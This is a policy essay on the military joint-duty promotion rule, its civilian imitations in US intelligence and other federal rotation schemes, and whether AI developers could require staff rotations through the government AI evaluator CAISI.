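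Congress wanted a group of officers who would return to joint work throughout their careers, but it did not get one. In *The Joint Officer*, Carpenter (2011) was still urging the Pentagon to create career paths for joint professionals.

The services probably sent better officers to joint posts after 1986. The change was clearest on the Joint Staff and among the Navy's surface officers, and much weaker in other joint posts. The promotion requirement very likely contributed, since the share of new generals and admirals with joint experience rose as waivers became rarer. But the targets also gave the services a reason to send better officers.

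### What officers thought of joint duty

RAND sent a survey to the holders of more than 15,000 posts that were candidates for the joint list. Most of the officers surveyed were already serving in joint posts. Among those who answered each question:

- 54% agreed that career officers eagerly sought joint duty, and 23% disagreed.
- 31% agreed that officers on joint duty were less competitive for promotion than those in comparable posts in their own service, and 42% disagreed.
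- 62% expected their current job to help them perform better in later posts in their own service.

RAND took the last answer as a possible sign that a joint culture was developing, but an officer might also have given that answer after learning to write better plans or manage a larger staff.

Only 18% of generals and admirals thought joint duty put officers at a disadvantage in promotion, compared with 36% of lieutenant colonels and Navy commanders. The generals and admirals had already received the promotion that the lower-ranking officers were worried about, and officers whose careers had suffered from joint duty were unlikely to be among them.

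In 2002, GAO surveyed 557 officers in joint posts and held focus groups with 513. The officers served on the Joint Staff and at commands and defense agencies in the United States, Europe and Korea. GAO did not choose them at random, so its percentages describe only the officers who took part. About 70% of those surveyed said joint duty had helped their careers at least moderately, and focus group participants said they expected joint assignments and accepted them willingly.

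The Army, Air Force and Marine officers most often named broader experience as the main attraction of joint duty, while the Navy officers most often named better prospects of promotion. In all four services, officers said the greatest drawback was time away from their own service. Many did not want to become joint specialists, because they feared further joint tours that could hurt their chances of promotion. They seem to have accepted one joint tour as a normal and even useful part of a career, without wanting to specialize in joint work.

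The services' choices support the same conclusion. In the 2001 academic year, the Air Force filled almost 98% of its places at the Joint Forces Staff College, which trains officers for joint posts, but the Navy filled only 67%. GAO concluded that narrow loyalty to one's own service still prevailed 16 years after the law.

Thie, Harrell and colleagues (2005) saw a bigger change, writing in *Framing a Strategic Approach for Joint Officer Management* that the law had "forged a cultural revolution". General John Shalikashvili, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote in 1996 that people from every service sought joint assignments, but added that they needed one to become generals or admirals. The Congressional Research Service described a less attractive side of this, "joint careerism", in which officers manoeuvred for joint posts to advance themselves.

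These surveys are weak tests of whether attitudes changed, because neither has a counterpart from before 1986. Both also mostly reached people in joint posts, so they provide little evidence about officers who had avoided those posts. RAND helped analyse another large survey in 2005, but *A Strategic Approach to Joint Officer Management* (Harrell, Thie and colleagues, 2009) used it mainly to identify posts that required or provided joint experience.

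The survey questions were mostly about careers. An officer can think joint duty is good for his career and still believe that the Air Force exaggerates what bombing can achieve. The surveys suggest that officers became willing to serve in joint posts, but they provide little evidence that officers came to trust the other services more or became less inclined to put their own first.

### The Gulf War and Operation Anaconda

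The law's admirers point mainly to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait with a six-week air campaign and a ground campaign of about 100 hours. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the head of Central Command, directed American forces from every service. The war went far better than the failed attempt to rescue hostages in Iran in 1980 and the muddled invasion of Grenada in 1983. Thie and colleagues cite it and later operations in Bosnia, Afghanistan and Iraq as evidence of how effective the joint force had become.

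The Gulf War victory also had other causes. *Grading Goldwater-Nichols at Forty Years* (Wills, 2024) attributes it to the strategy, technology and tactics that the United States had developed during the Cold War. Schwarzkopf also had more than five months to prepare, and the enemy could do little to stop him.

Even if the 1986 law deserves much of the credit, that credit may belong to provisions other than the promotion rule. The law also made the chairman of the Joint Chiefs the president's principal military adviser and gave him a deputy. It gave the heads of the combatant commands fuller authority over the forces assigned to them, including the right to convene courts martial. Schwarzkopf could use his new authority at once, without waiting for a new generation of officers.

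The personnel rules were just over four years old when the air campaign began. An officer who started a full joint tour of three and a half years on the day the law passed would have finished in April 1990, leaving nine months to win promotion and reach a post where his experience could affect the war. Schwarzkopf had become a general in the late 1970s and then served at Pacific Command, a joint headquarters in Hawaii, when no law required it.

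The services still had trouble working together. A single daily order assigned targets to aircraft from every service, but the Navy's carriers could not receive it electronically, so couriers flew copies out to the ships. A promotion rule could not have fixed incompatible equipment quickly, but officers with more joint experience might have noticed the problem before the war.

The services coordinated much less well in March 2002 during Operation Anaconda, an attack on al-Qaeda and Taliban fighters in the Shah-i-Kot valley in eastern Afghanistan. Army Major General Franklin Hagenbeck commanded the ground operation but did not control all the special operations troops in the valley. The Air Force's senior commanders learned the details of the plan only shortly before the attack and had little time to arrange air support.

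The Army had brought no artillery and faced a far stronger enemy than its planners had expected. Infantry under fire therefore depended heavily on aircraft, which crowded into a small space above the valley. Eight Americans died. Hagenbeck later complained publicly that some air support had arrived slowly, and Air Force officers replied that the Army had left them out of the planning.

By then the personnel rules were more than 15 years old, so it was hard to blame the poor coordination on their being new. An Army staff that understood air operations should have called the Air Force planners earlier. But one badly coordinated battle does not prove that joint duty taught officers nothing. Two-star generals like Hagenbeck had generally won their first star in the 1990s, when waivers were still common. The coordination might also have been worse without the law.

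The 1986 law as a whole plausibly improved joint operations. The changes to command are a more likely cause than the promotion rule, because they took effect sooner and directly affected who gave orders to whom. Even Wills, who thinks the law has mostly failed, wants to keep its changes to operational command. We can't tell from the wars whether the promotion rule also helped.

### The critics and the thirty-year review

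Katherine Kuzminski complained to Task & Purpose that officers can treat joint duty as "box checking," and the low share of specialists who ever returned to it gives her complaint some support. Shorter tours have made the problem worse. Carpenter quotes a congressional report from the mid-1980s that criticized the average Joint Staff tour of about 30 months as too short. An officer can now qualify for promotion to general after 22 months of joint duty.

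A defender of the rule could reply that motives matter less than the critics suppose. An officer who goes to Central Command only because he wants to become a general still spends nearly two years planning operations with people from other services, which he might never have done under the old system.

Critics also say that joint duty leaves officers with too little practice in their own profession. Wills argues that future admirals now have fewer chances to lead at junior and middle ranks. RAND answered that joint assignments change who fills each post but not the total number of posts. When a strong officer goes to the Joint Staff, someone else takes the post he would have filled in his own service. Whether the armed forces gain depends on whether he is more useful on the Joint Staff than he would have been commanding a ship. RAND knew of no study that had compared the two, so neither critics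 nor defenders have shown whether joint duty does more harm than good.

Another criticism, made by Wills, is that the law led to a large joint bureaucracy in the Pentagon. According to GAO, the number of posts on the joint list rose by 11%, from 8,217 in 1988 to 9,146 in 2001, while the armed forces were shrinking by more than a third. But many joint posts existed before anyone listed them, so a longer list does not necessarily mean a larger staff. The promotion rule did give the services a reason to want a longer list, because each added post made it easier to qualify a future general.

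The Senate Armed Services Committee, under John McCain, began a series of hearings on these complaints in late 2015, as the law approached its thirtieth anniversary. James Locher, who had led the Senate staff study in 1985, testified. According to Wills, Locher had graded the law against nine objectives after 10, 20 and 30 years. The Congressional Research Service quotes his 1996 verdict that the personnel rules had improved the management of joint officers but that the Pentagon still had no clear idea of what joint officers it needed.

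The Pentagon was reviewing the law at the same time. The Congressional Research Service's *Goldwater-Nichols and the Evolution of Officer Joint Professional Military Education (JPME)* links possible personnel changes to Force of the Future, a programme Defense Secretary Ash Carter launched in November 2015 to recruit and keep talented people. In April 2016 Carter proposed cutting the standard joint tour from three years to two and counting more kinds of work as joint, and Congress did both in that year's defense act.

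Congress kept joint duty as a condition of promotion to general, but loosened the rule after officers complained that it took up too much of their careers. This made it easier for officers to treat joint duty as a formality. After 30 years, neither the Senate nor the Pentagon had seriously proposed a return to the old system, which suggests that they thought the requirement useful, though they had no measure of how much it had achieved.

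### A comparison that would isolate the rule

The law covered all the services at once, so none can serve as a comparison. The best substitute is probably the Navy's nuclear officers, whom Congress allowed to become one-star admirals without joint duty until January 1997. Most other Navy officers needed either joint duty or a waiver. Both groups worked under the same top commanders and the same new chain of command, and the promotion-rate targets applied to both.

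A researcher could compare the performance reports of officers whom the Navy sent to joint posts before 1986 with those of officers it sent in the early 1990s, separately for each group. The estimated effect of the one-star requirement would be:

Effect = change among officers who needed joint duty − change among nuclear officers

Suppose, using invented figures, that the share of joint officers with top ratings rose from 20% to 45% among aviators and from 20% to 35% among nuclear officers. The nuclear officers' 15-point rise would reflect changes other than the requirement. The remaining 10 points of the aviators' 25-point rise would be the estimated effect of the requirement.

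This would probably understate the effect, because nuclear officers still needed joint duty to earn a second star. Kovach's data already separate submariners, who include most of the nuclear officers, from surface officers and aviators. But the promotion boards Kovach studied met from 1988 on, so a researcher would also need older personnel files.

The same comparison could not settle the other two questions, because nobody can now survey the officers of 1985, and nuclear officers and aviators took part in the same wars. The armed forces could still test what joint duty teaches by randomly assigning equally promising majors to joint posts or posts in their own service. Years later, judges who did not know the officers' histories could score them in a wargame involving several services. That experiment would measure only the value of the posting. The promotion rule works by changing who asks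 for a joint post and whom the services are willing to send, and random assignment would remove both choices.

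## What happened when civilian agencies copied the rule

The US intelligence agencies provide the closest civilian test of the joint-duty rule, because Congress told them to copy it as far as practical. Official inquiries into the September 11 attacks and the mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons blamed both failures partly on agencies such as the CIA, FBI and NSA not sharing information. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 put a Director of National Intelligence in charge of all the agencies. It also required the director to make service in more than one agency a condition of promotion to posts of the director's choosing.

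The agencies had already tried rotation without a promotion requirement. An officer assignment programme began in February 2000 and failed, according to Hayden, McConnell and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a True Culture of Collaboration Through Civilian Joint Duty*. Few employees thought it would lead to promotion, and many thought it would hurt their careers, because the people who could promote them were in their home agency. Military officers had the same worry before 1986. Michael Hayden used to run the CIA and NSA, Michael McConnell was the second Director of National Intelligence, and their two co-authors managed the programme that replaced the failed one. All four want the new programme to succeed but are frank about its faults.

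### How the intelligence rule works

The Director of National Intelligence issued the basic directive in May 2006 and detailed instructions in June 2007, according to GAO's *Intelligence Community Personnel* (2012). Civilians need "joint duty credit" before they can rise above grade 15, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, into senior executive or equivalent expert posts. They normally earn it by working for another intelligence agency for at least 12 months. One posting is enough for a career, according to *What is the IC Civilian Joint Duty Program?*, published by the director's office (ODNI). The leadership planned to phase in the rule over three years, starting with officials who report directly to the head of an agency.

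Suppose a grade 14 analyst at the NSA wants to become a senior executive, and the FBI advertises a joint duty vacancy. The NSA first holds a competition to decide whom to nominate, and the FBI then chooses among all the agencies' nominees. If it picks her, the two agencies sign a memorandum on the terms of her posting and settle who will pay her salary. After a year she returns to the NSA, whose joint duty office decides whether she has earned joint duty credit.

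An agency therefore judges whether its own staff have met the requirement, and it has a reason to be generous. Staff can also earn credit outside the intelligence agencies, in some liaison jobs and task forces, or in designated posts inside their home agency. Deployment to a combat zone for 179 days counts as a full year. The home-agency posts are the riskiest exception, because similar "joint equivalent" jobs had made the Pentagon's rule almost worthless before 1986. ODNI wanted a short list of these posts and the agencies wanted a long one. One senior official told Hayden and colleagues that the meetings about the list were among the "worst bureaucratic knife fights" he had seen in 30 years of government.

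Agencies also fought for months over who could grant waivers. The 2004 law required the director to respect the powers of cabinet secretaries, which include choosing their own senior civilians. Nearly all the intelligence agencies other than the CIA belong to cabinet departments, so the director could not simply overrule the secretaries. The White House declined to settle the argument. Under the compromise, the director can waive the requirement for most agencies, and the under secretary of defense for intelligence can waive it for those in the Pentagon, including Adler's. In 2012 ODNI officials told GAO that they did not expect to grant waivers in future, a much stricter policy than the Pentagon applied to its generals in the 1990s.

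Agency officials called the resulting directive a "treaty". The 1986 act applied within one department, whose secretary could order officers to take a post. The intelligence rule covers several departments and depends on their leaders continuing to cooperate. Most of the civilians it covers cannot be ordered to move.

### Who went, and what they learned

By 2012, 18 of the 19 organisations covered by the rule were taking part. The exception was the Coast Guard, which wanted to study its workforce first but had a hiring freeze and a vacancy in the job responsible for the study. GAO warned that the Coast Guard might become unable to promote any of its civilian intelligence staff to senior executive posts.

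Early compliance was easier because many of the people in the most senior posts, and many of their likely successors, had already worked in another agency when the rule was introduced. Hayden and colleagues attributed this to "sheer good luck". A high share of qualified executives in the first few years would therefore be weak evidence of the rule's effect.

It is less clear that the rule attracted the right people. Agencies advertised jobs and hoped for good applicants, a practice that became known as "post and pray". By 2017 several agency heads were complaining about the quality of the volunteers, particularly those running agencies in unpopular places or with especially hard missions. This weakens the argument that a promotion requirement is enough to make the best people come forward. Anyone who hopes to become an executive has a reason to apply, including people whose own agency sees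 little future for them, but agencies still have a reason to keep their best staff. Under a USAJOBS job notice, joint duty applicants from outside ODNI need their supervisor's approval, so a manager can still block a good analyst from leaving.

In late 2008 the agencies got round this problem. Their top career administrators showed one another their succession plans, including which future leaders still needed a posting elsewhere, and then traded those people. Hayden and colleagues recommended making the exchange permanent, but the agencies never repeated it. The exchange is the best evidence that agencies will release strong candidates if they can see whom they will get in return, though the only account comes from people who favoured the idea.

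There is even less evidence on cooperation. Officials told GAO that joint duty had improved collaboration, widened people's networks and given them a better understanding of other agencies. ODNI had an optional survey for returning staff, but too few responded for the results to mean much. It also tracked promotion rates and the number of people with joint-duty credit, but set no goals for either. In a 2008 staff survey, only 36% of intelligence employees said it was easy to work with colleagues outside their own agency. A later rise in that figure would have been encouraging, but new computer systems and rules on sharing information could also have caused it.

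ODNI's newer *IC Civilian Joint Duty Program Implementation Guidance* requires agencies to report how many people they promoted during a rotation or within one promotion cycle of its end. At the senior level, this measure still does not show whether people learned anything from the rotation. People with joint-duty credit are bound to do better on it because the rule bars most others from promotion.

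### Confusion at the top

The programme's purpose seemed unclear. Some agencies told the auditors it was mainly for cooperation, and others said career development. Some sent mostly intelligence analysts, while others regularly sent personnel and administrative staff. Of 12 organisations that reported where their staff were on rotation, 10 had at least one person outside the intelligence agencies.

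The inspector general had found the same confusion in 2009. The ODNI Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* also describes uneven support from senior leaders and hosts who were unprepared for their visitors. It made 20 recommendations. The office later told GAO that it had carried out all of them, but GAO found that several of the problems remained.

Frequent changes of management probably made things worse. Six people ran the joint duty office between 2007 and 2012, and the last five stayed four to ten months each. They interpreted the programme differently and did not pass on what they had learned. ODNI then downgraded the job from a senior executive post to grade 15 and advertised it partly as a joint duty assignment, which made another early departure more likely.

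The military rule combined schooling with a posting, but in practice the civilian version required only the posting. ODNI had planned a leadership course for everyone who did joint duty, but waived the requirement until the course existed and then cancelled the course. It developed three shorter courses instead, but none of the agencies that answered the auditors could name a joint duty participant who had received credit for one. Officials said they kept the courses short because civilian agencies, unlike the armed forces, had no spare people to cover for those in class.

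Within days of Bill Pulte becoming acting director in June 2026, ODNI, which houses the programme, dismissed six people and returned 45 to their home agencies, according to CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* (2026). Pulte announced a 30% staff reduction the next month, according to DiMolfetta's *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote* (2026). By November his successor, Jay Clayton, was asking some of the returned staff to come back, according to an NBC News report quoted in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026).

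It is unclear how many of them were working towards joint duty credit. People on loan had an employer to go back to, unlike those Pulte dismissed. But someone sent home after eight months would normally fall short of the 12 needed for promotion, through no fault of their own. A promotion rule for AI developers would need to protect staff whose postings CAISI cuts short.

### Schemes without a promotion requirement

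The federal government has tried other ways to rotate civilians, but none made service elsewhere a firm condition of promotion. In May 2007 President Bush ordered a programme to give national security professionals shared education, training and experience. A small office coordinated the programme with staff borrowed from several departments. The Pentagon housed the office at first, and other departments came to see the programme as the Pentagon's own. In 2012 the office moved to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency. The office had no borrowed staff after May 2014, according to GAO's *National Security Personnel* (2015).

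In 2010 the auditors counted 225 courses, exercises and other activities for these professionals that were meant to improve cooperation between agencies. Only seven were rotation programmes.

Congress tried to change that with a rotation programme in the defence act for fiscal 2013. The programme had a low minimum of 20 participants from the whole executive branch in each fiscal year from 2014 to 2017. By September 2015, the end of the second year, there should have been at least 40 placements, but nobody had taken part.

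The programme stalled because no organisation accepted responsibility for the next step. A committee with members from the White House, OPM and the main security departments published a strategy in March 2014, but left out the minimum of 20. The departments were supposed to identify posts and people, but told GAO they were waiting for guidance from OPM. OPM said the departments did not need any. OPM also had not written the promised guidance on employees' rights when they returned, which a cautious civil servant would probably want to see before leaving.

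In December 2015 President Obama set a target for 15% of the Senior Executive Service, the government's top career managers, to spend at least 120 days in a different role during fiscal 2017. A move within the same department could count, so agencies could have met the target without sending anyone to another department. Obama left office less than four months into that fiscal year. It is hard to establish how many executives moved because of the target.

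The newest scheme is the federal cyber rotation programme, which Congress authorised in June 2022. It lets civil servants in cyber jobs work at another agency for six months to a year. Participation is voluntary, and the law expires after five years. There is too little public evidence on the programme's use to judge whether it has succeeded.

| Scheme | Incentive for the employee | Participation | Fate |
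|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence officer assignments, 2000 | Experience | Unclear | Failed |
| Intelligence joint duty, 2006–07 | Eligibility for senior promotion | 18 of 19 organisations by 2012 | Requirement still in force in 2024 |
| National security professionals, 2007 | Education, training and experience | Unclear | Coordinating office had no borrowed staff after May 2014 |
| National security rotation, 2013 | Professional development | Nobody by September 2015 | Not running by then |
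| Senior executive target, 2015 | Experience; the target applied to agencies | Unclear | Overtaken by a change of president; effect unclear |
| Cyber rotation, 2022 | Experience in another agency | Unclear | Written to expire in 2027 |

### What happened after people returned

A rotation helps the home organisation only if someone uses what the returning employee has learned. GAO examined whether this happened in exchanges run by the State Department and the Army. State lends diplomats to military commanders as foreign policy advisers, and the Army's staff college places officers in civilian agencies. GAO surveyed people who had been on rotation in fiscal 2009 and asked about the job they held afterwards.

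GAO's *Interagency Collaboration* (2012) concluded that good rotations can build people's skills in working with other agencies and give them useful contacts, but only if they are a "win-win" for the individual and the organisations involved. A general who needs advice on a foreign government can clearly use a diplomat's help, but it is less clear what the diplomat's old office gains while she is away, or whether her next job will involve the military at all.

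The State Department had not been evaluating its rotations routinely. The auditors recommended that it do so for both the adviser programme and its other rotations, according to Simons Center's *Report evaluates State and Army personnel rotation programs*. They also wanted the Army's college to work with host agencies on better orientation materials. Without regular evaluations, State could learn from its diplomats that a posting had been valuable, but it would struggle to show that the department had made any use of it.

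In 2009 the inspector general found that the intelligence agencies also had not properly planned for or supported staff returning from temporary assignments. By 2012 a few had improved. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, approved candidates in advance, chose suitable postings for them and planned what they would do afterwards. Returning State Department staff briefed their colleagues on what they had learned. The FBI was starting a compulsory class for anyone leaving on a temporary assignment, which would cover how to fit back in.

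ODNI's later guidance requires agencies to report the posts they have arranged for returning staff. That should prevent the worst outcome, in which someone comes back to find no proper job, but the reports do not show whether the new post uses what the person learned while away. An NSA analyst who has spent a year at the FBI might return to a team that works with the FBI every day or to one that never does, and both would count as successful returns.

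### Why some schemes lasted

A promotion requirement is the most obvious difference between the intelligence scheme that lasted and the one that failed. Without one, the earlier scheme gave staff little reason to risk their careers on a rotation. But the later scheme also had a law behind it, a new director with a staff, and unusual attention from senior leaders after September 11. A single comparison is not enough to separate the effects of these changes. The State Department's adviser programme also suggests that an exchange can work without a promotion requirement if the host badly wants the visitor.

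Central control seems to affect the quality of participants more than whether a scheme survives. The intelligence rule has survived with little control over who goes where, but the agencies complained about the volunteers and got their best results when they planned the moves together. The 2013 programme, which had a legal target and several responsible bodies but nobody clearly in charge, shows that some control is still necessary.

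Money probably affects which organisations can take part. Some intelligence agencies could pay for a replacement while an employee was away, but others struggled to cover the gap. One was about to ban its staff from any posting where it would have to keep paying them. ODNI had a fund to cover fewer than 50 vacated jobs, first come, first served. The Drug Enforcement Administration, the Air Force and the Navy used it most often. The CIA, NSA, FBI and three other agencies were not eligible, yet all six took part in joint duty. ODNI officials said the fund met the demand, but an agency that had given up on rotation would not have applied. There is too little evidence from the weaker schemes to tell whether more money would have saved them.

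A shared employer is not enough to get staff to rotate. Every participant in the 2013 programme would have worked for the federal government before, during and after the rotation, yet it attracted nobody. The armed services also shared a single secretary with authority over all of them. The intelligence agencies did not, and needed cabinet departments to negotiate an agreement before they could enforce a rule that Congress had already asked for. OpenAI and CAISI have even less in common, so they would need to agree on pay, credit and the right to return before any researcher moved.

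## How careers in AI firms differ from military careers

The armed forces decide who becomes an officer, where each officer serves and what each rank earns, and no other American employer can offer military rank. The intelligence agencies had less control over their civilians and found the joint-duty rule harder to run. AI developers have even less control because their best people can work almost anywhere.

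### Joining at any level

Military officers nearly always start at the lowest officer rank. According to the Congressional Research Service, the services mostly reserve direct entry at higher ranks for people with civilian skills they need, such as doctors, lawyers and chaplains. Congress expected an officer to take 9 to 11 years to become a major and 21 to 23 to become a colonel. A service can therefore identify its possible generals long in advance and find time for a joint tour.

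Stanley McChrystal, a retired general, has argued that many chief executives could become generals tomorrow. Critics replied that leading troops takes deep knowledge of military systems and tactics. If Congress had let executives enter the military as generals, the joint-duty rule would have had to cover generals who had never served as majors.

AI developers already hire people directly into senior posts. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, moved from Google to Anthropic in June 2026, and nobody expects such a recruit to start in a junior post. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British firm that tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. The firm found that Anthropic's research and engineering staff had grown by about 152% a year. At that rate, at least 60% of those staff at any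 given time have worked there for less than a year.

The rule would therefore have to cover everyone who holds a senior post and give outside recruits perhaps two years to complete their service. The drawback is that a new head of research might leave for the government just as she had learned her job.

### Leaving for a rival

A colonel passed over for promotion cannot become a general somewhere else and must normally retire after 30 years of service. Officers can usually resign once they have served their initial obligation, but they can retire with a pension after 20 years, so an officer with 15 has a strong reason to stay.

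A researcher can leave one developer and start a similar job at another. Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI. Of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

The table combines Zeki's figures with older ones from SignalFire, a venture capital firm. SignalFire counted the people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still with the same employer two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Zeki's ratios are for 2025, except DeepMind's, which is for the third quarter of 2026.

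| Developer | Recruits still there after two years | People hired for each one who left |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 |

Neither set of figures quite fits the question. The recruits in SignalFire's figures joined before the recent surge in pay, and Zeki left out managers and executives, the people a promotion rule would mostly apply to. But senior people do move. Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, left in August after 27 years at Google.

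Fortune (2025) reported that companies were using strict non-compete agreements to keep their researchers. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most of these agreements.

A promotion rule that only one developer adopts will fail because researchers can move freely between firms. If only DeepMind required government service for promotion, a researcher who wanted the higher title without the service could get it at Anthropic, and DeepMind would soon grant exceptions to anyone it was afraid of losing.

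### Promotion boards and technical influence

Congress limits the number of officers at each senior rank, so promotion boards turn away many candidates who could do the job. In February 2016 there were 886 generals and admirals among about 228,000 officers. When Congress passed the law behind the current system in 1980, it expected only about 1.6% of new officers to reach one-star rank. If the joint-duty rule excludes one colonel, the service normally has another who is nearly as good.

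At an AI developer, founders and managers decide whom to promote, and they can create a post for someone they want to keep. There may be only one obvious person to lead the next large training run. Barring her for lack of a rotation would hurt the firm far more than passing over a colonel hurts the Army, so firms would press hard for waivers. A fixed number of waivers per firm each year would let a developer promote an indispensable candidate without exempting everyone.

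A bigger problem is that power at a developer does not always follow rank. A captain with a good idea for a campaign needs a general to adopt it, but a researcher who manages no one can find a better way to train a model and see the whole company using it within weeks. She may share the title "member of technical staff" with hundreds of colleagues and may never want a different one.

If the rule defined covered posts by the decisions their holders make, it would reach whoever approves a training run or a release, but it would miss people who shape a model without approving either. An exemption for scientific and technical experts, like the military's, would let even more people with influence avoid service. The rule therefore cannot ensure that everyone who shapes a frontier model has worked for a government evaluator. It could still ensure that the executive who decides how long testers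 get with a model has worked as a tester, which is probably more useful than covering everyone.

### Salaries and unvested shares

An officer's basic pay depends on rank and years of service, so moving from an Army post to a joint one costs the officer little or nothing, whereas moving from an AI firm into government could cost a researcher millions of dollars.

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November 2026, at $83 each. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, puts employees' combined holdings at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million for each of 5,300 people. Much of this is in stock options, which let staff buy shares at a price set earlier. According to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, employees held about 1.8 billion options at an average price of $2.91, so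 the average option was worth about $80 at the offering price.

The average is misleading because early recruits hold much more than recent ones. Cameron also quotes an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million each, which would be about half the staff.

Someone that rich may want a promotion but does not need one, so she can turn down the posting and keep her current job without losing anything she cares about. Leaving will also get easier, because staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, and another 35% once the company has reported its 2026 earnings.

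For newer staff, the main issue is unvested shares, which a company has promised but not yet handed over. Developers commonly release them in instalments over four years and stop when the employee leaves. If the instalments stopped during government service, a researcher with a hypothetical $8 million grant would lose $4 million on a two-year tour and $1 million on a six-month tour. The government could not cover this loss, since Mahmood notes that most federal staff can earn no more than $250,600 a year, even with bonuses.

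The promotion rule could still work despite the difference in pay, but developers would have to keep vesting employees' shares during a tour with a government evaluator. Those employees would keep a financial interest in the developer, which federal conflict-of-interest law is meant to prevent.

### Two-year tours and four-month models

An officer who reaches general spends less than a tenth of their career on a 22-month joint tour. What the officer knows about moving an Army division is unlikely to be out of date when the tour ends.

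AI research changes much faster than military work. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions three versions of Anthropic's Opus model (4.7, 4.8 and 5) that disappointed users, all released in less than a year. At that pace, a researcher on a two-year tour would miss at least six releases. If Anthropic's research staff kept growing at its recent rate, she would also return to a department more than six times as large, where most people had never worked with her.

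Long tours also make little sense for the government. A visiting employee's knowledge of current training methods is most valuable in her first few months at CAISI, and by her second year she would know little more about them than the permanent staff.

Six-month rotations suit AI better than two-year ones because a visitor who already understands the models should become useful sooner than an officer who has never worked with another service. Developers could also split the requirement into two short tours, one early in a career and one just before a senior post.

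Security clearances are the main obstacle to short tours. Getting one can take so long that a visitor might finish her tour before she could see anything classified. The Institute for Law & AI points out that many frontier researchers are foreign nationals, who cannot get a clearance. A promotion rule that counted only classified work would permanently shut them out of senior posts, so unclassified testing would have to count as well.

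### How many postings the rule would need

Tour length also determines how many places the government must provide. Suppose developers need *P* newly qualified people each year, each tour lasts *T* years, and a share *s* of those who go on a tour return to a developer afterwards. Then *P* / *s* people must start each year, and each fills a place for *T* years:

Postings = *P* × *T* / *s*

Suppose, for illustration, that developers together need 40 people a year to return from government tours, and that 60% of those who go come back. About 67 people must then start a tour each year. The government needs about 133 postings at any time if tours last two years, or about 33 if they last six months.

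CAISI cannot come close to 133 on its budget of $10 million a year. The Institute for Law & AI counted slightly over 20 people there in November 2025, and ABC News reported in November 2026 that the centre had been losing staff. If each person costs $250,000 a year, including a salary near the top of the ordinary federal scale, benefits and an office, the whole budget would pay for 40 people. That would cover 20 regular staff and 20 visitors, with nothing left for computing power or other expenses.

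| | Two-year tours | Six-month tours |
|---|---|---|
| Postings needed | 133 | 33 |
| Cost if CAISSI pays salaries ($250,000 each) | $33 million | $8.3 million |
| Cost if developers pay salaries ($75,000 each for equipment, security and support) | $10 million | $2.5 million |
| People qualified each year with only 20 postings | 6 | 24 |

The centre could afford six-month tours if the developers kept paying their own employees. Even then, 33 visitors would outnumber the 20 regular staff meant to train them. If Congress doubled the budget to $20 million, as the House science committee has proposed, the centre could pay for 33 visitors and 47 regular staff, again before buying any computing power. It still could not afford two-year tours.

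The 60% return rate is a guess, but it may not be too pessimistic, since a third of the OpenAI recruits in SignalFire's data left within two years even without a government posting.

### Secrets that travel with people

Congress wanted officers on joint duty to bring their knowledge of their own service with them. The services prepare for the same wars and share one system for handling classified information, so telling a Navy colleague how the Army plans to cross a river is part of an Army officer's job.

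A researcher who told a colleague from another developer how her company trains its models could lose her job. Nolan notes that DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers to stop competitors from benefiting. A company that holds back finished papers for that long will be nervous about lending the people who wrote them, especially if they would share an office with visiting staff from OpenAI. According to the Institute for Law & AI, companies are reluctant to reveal even what kinds of experts they employ.

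Secrets could also leak when staff return to their companies. If a DeepMind researcher spends her tour testing an unreleased Anthropic model, she may work out something about how Anthropic built it. Federal law makes it a crime for government employees to disclose trade secrets they learn at work. But a useful hint can be as short as "they stopped filtering that data", and nobody could easily prove that her next experiment at DeepMind came from it.

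Short tours increase the risk that a visitor will take other firms' secrets back to her employer. Nearly everything she saw would still be useful after a six-month tour, whereas after two years, much of what she saw in her first months would be too old to help. But six months is also the tour length that would best protect her skills and that CAISSI could come closest to affording.

CAISI could keep visiting staff away from their rivals' models and have them design tests or practise on models that anyone can download, including the Chinese ones that Britain's AI Security Institute has studied. The rule would still serve part of its purpose, because a future executive would learn how to test a model and how a model can mislead its testers. But secrecy would mean she saw less of how the government deals with a developer that withholds information, which may be the experience she most needs.

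### What firms could copy without a law

Developers could adopt the parts of the military system that protect people who go on rotation, and the easiest to copy is the right to return. The Institute for Law & AI wants members of its proposed reserve corps to have job protections like those of military reservists. Federal law generally requires employers to give returning reservists the job they would have reached if they had never left, as long as their absences total no more than five years.

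It is simple to work out what job an absent employee would have reached in a factory where seniority decides who becomes a foreman, but nobody knows this in a research department without a clear career ladder. A developer could at least guarantee a returning researcher her level and pay, and a place on a project as important as the one she left. If such a guarantee raised the return rate from 60% to 90%, the example would need 22 six-month postings instead of 33, which is close to what CAISSI could afford now.

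Developers could also keep releasing shares to staff while they are away. With the invented $8 million grant, 33 people on tour across the industry would receive about $67 million in shares a year in total. The industry could easily afford this, since Anthropic alone had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Losing the researchers' work would hurt the firms much more than the expense of the shares.

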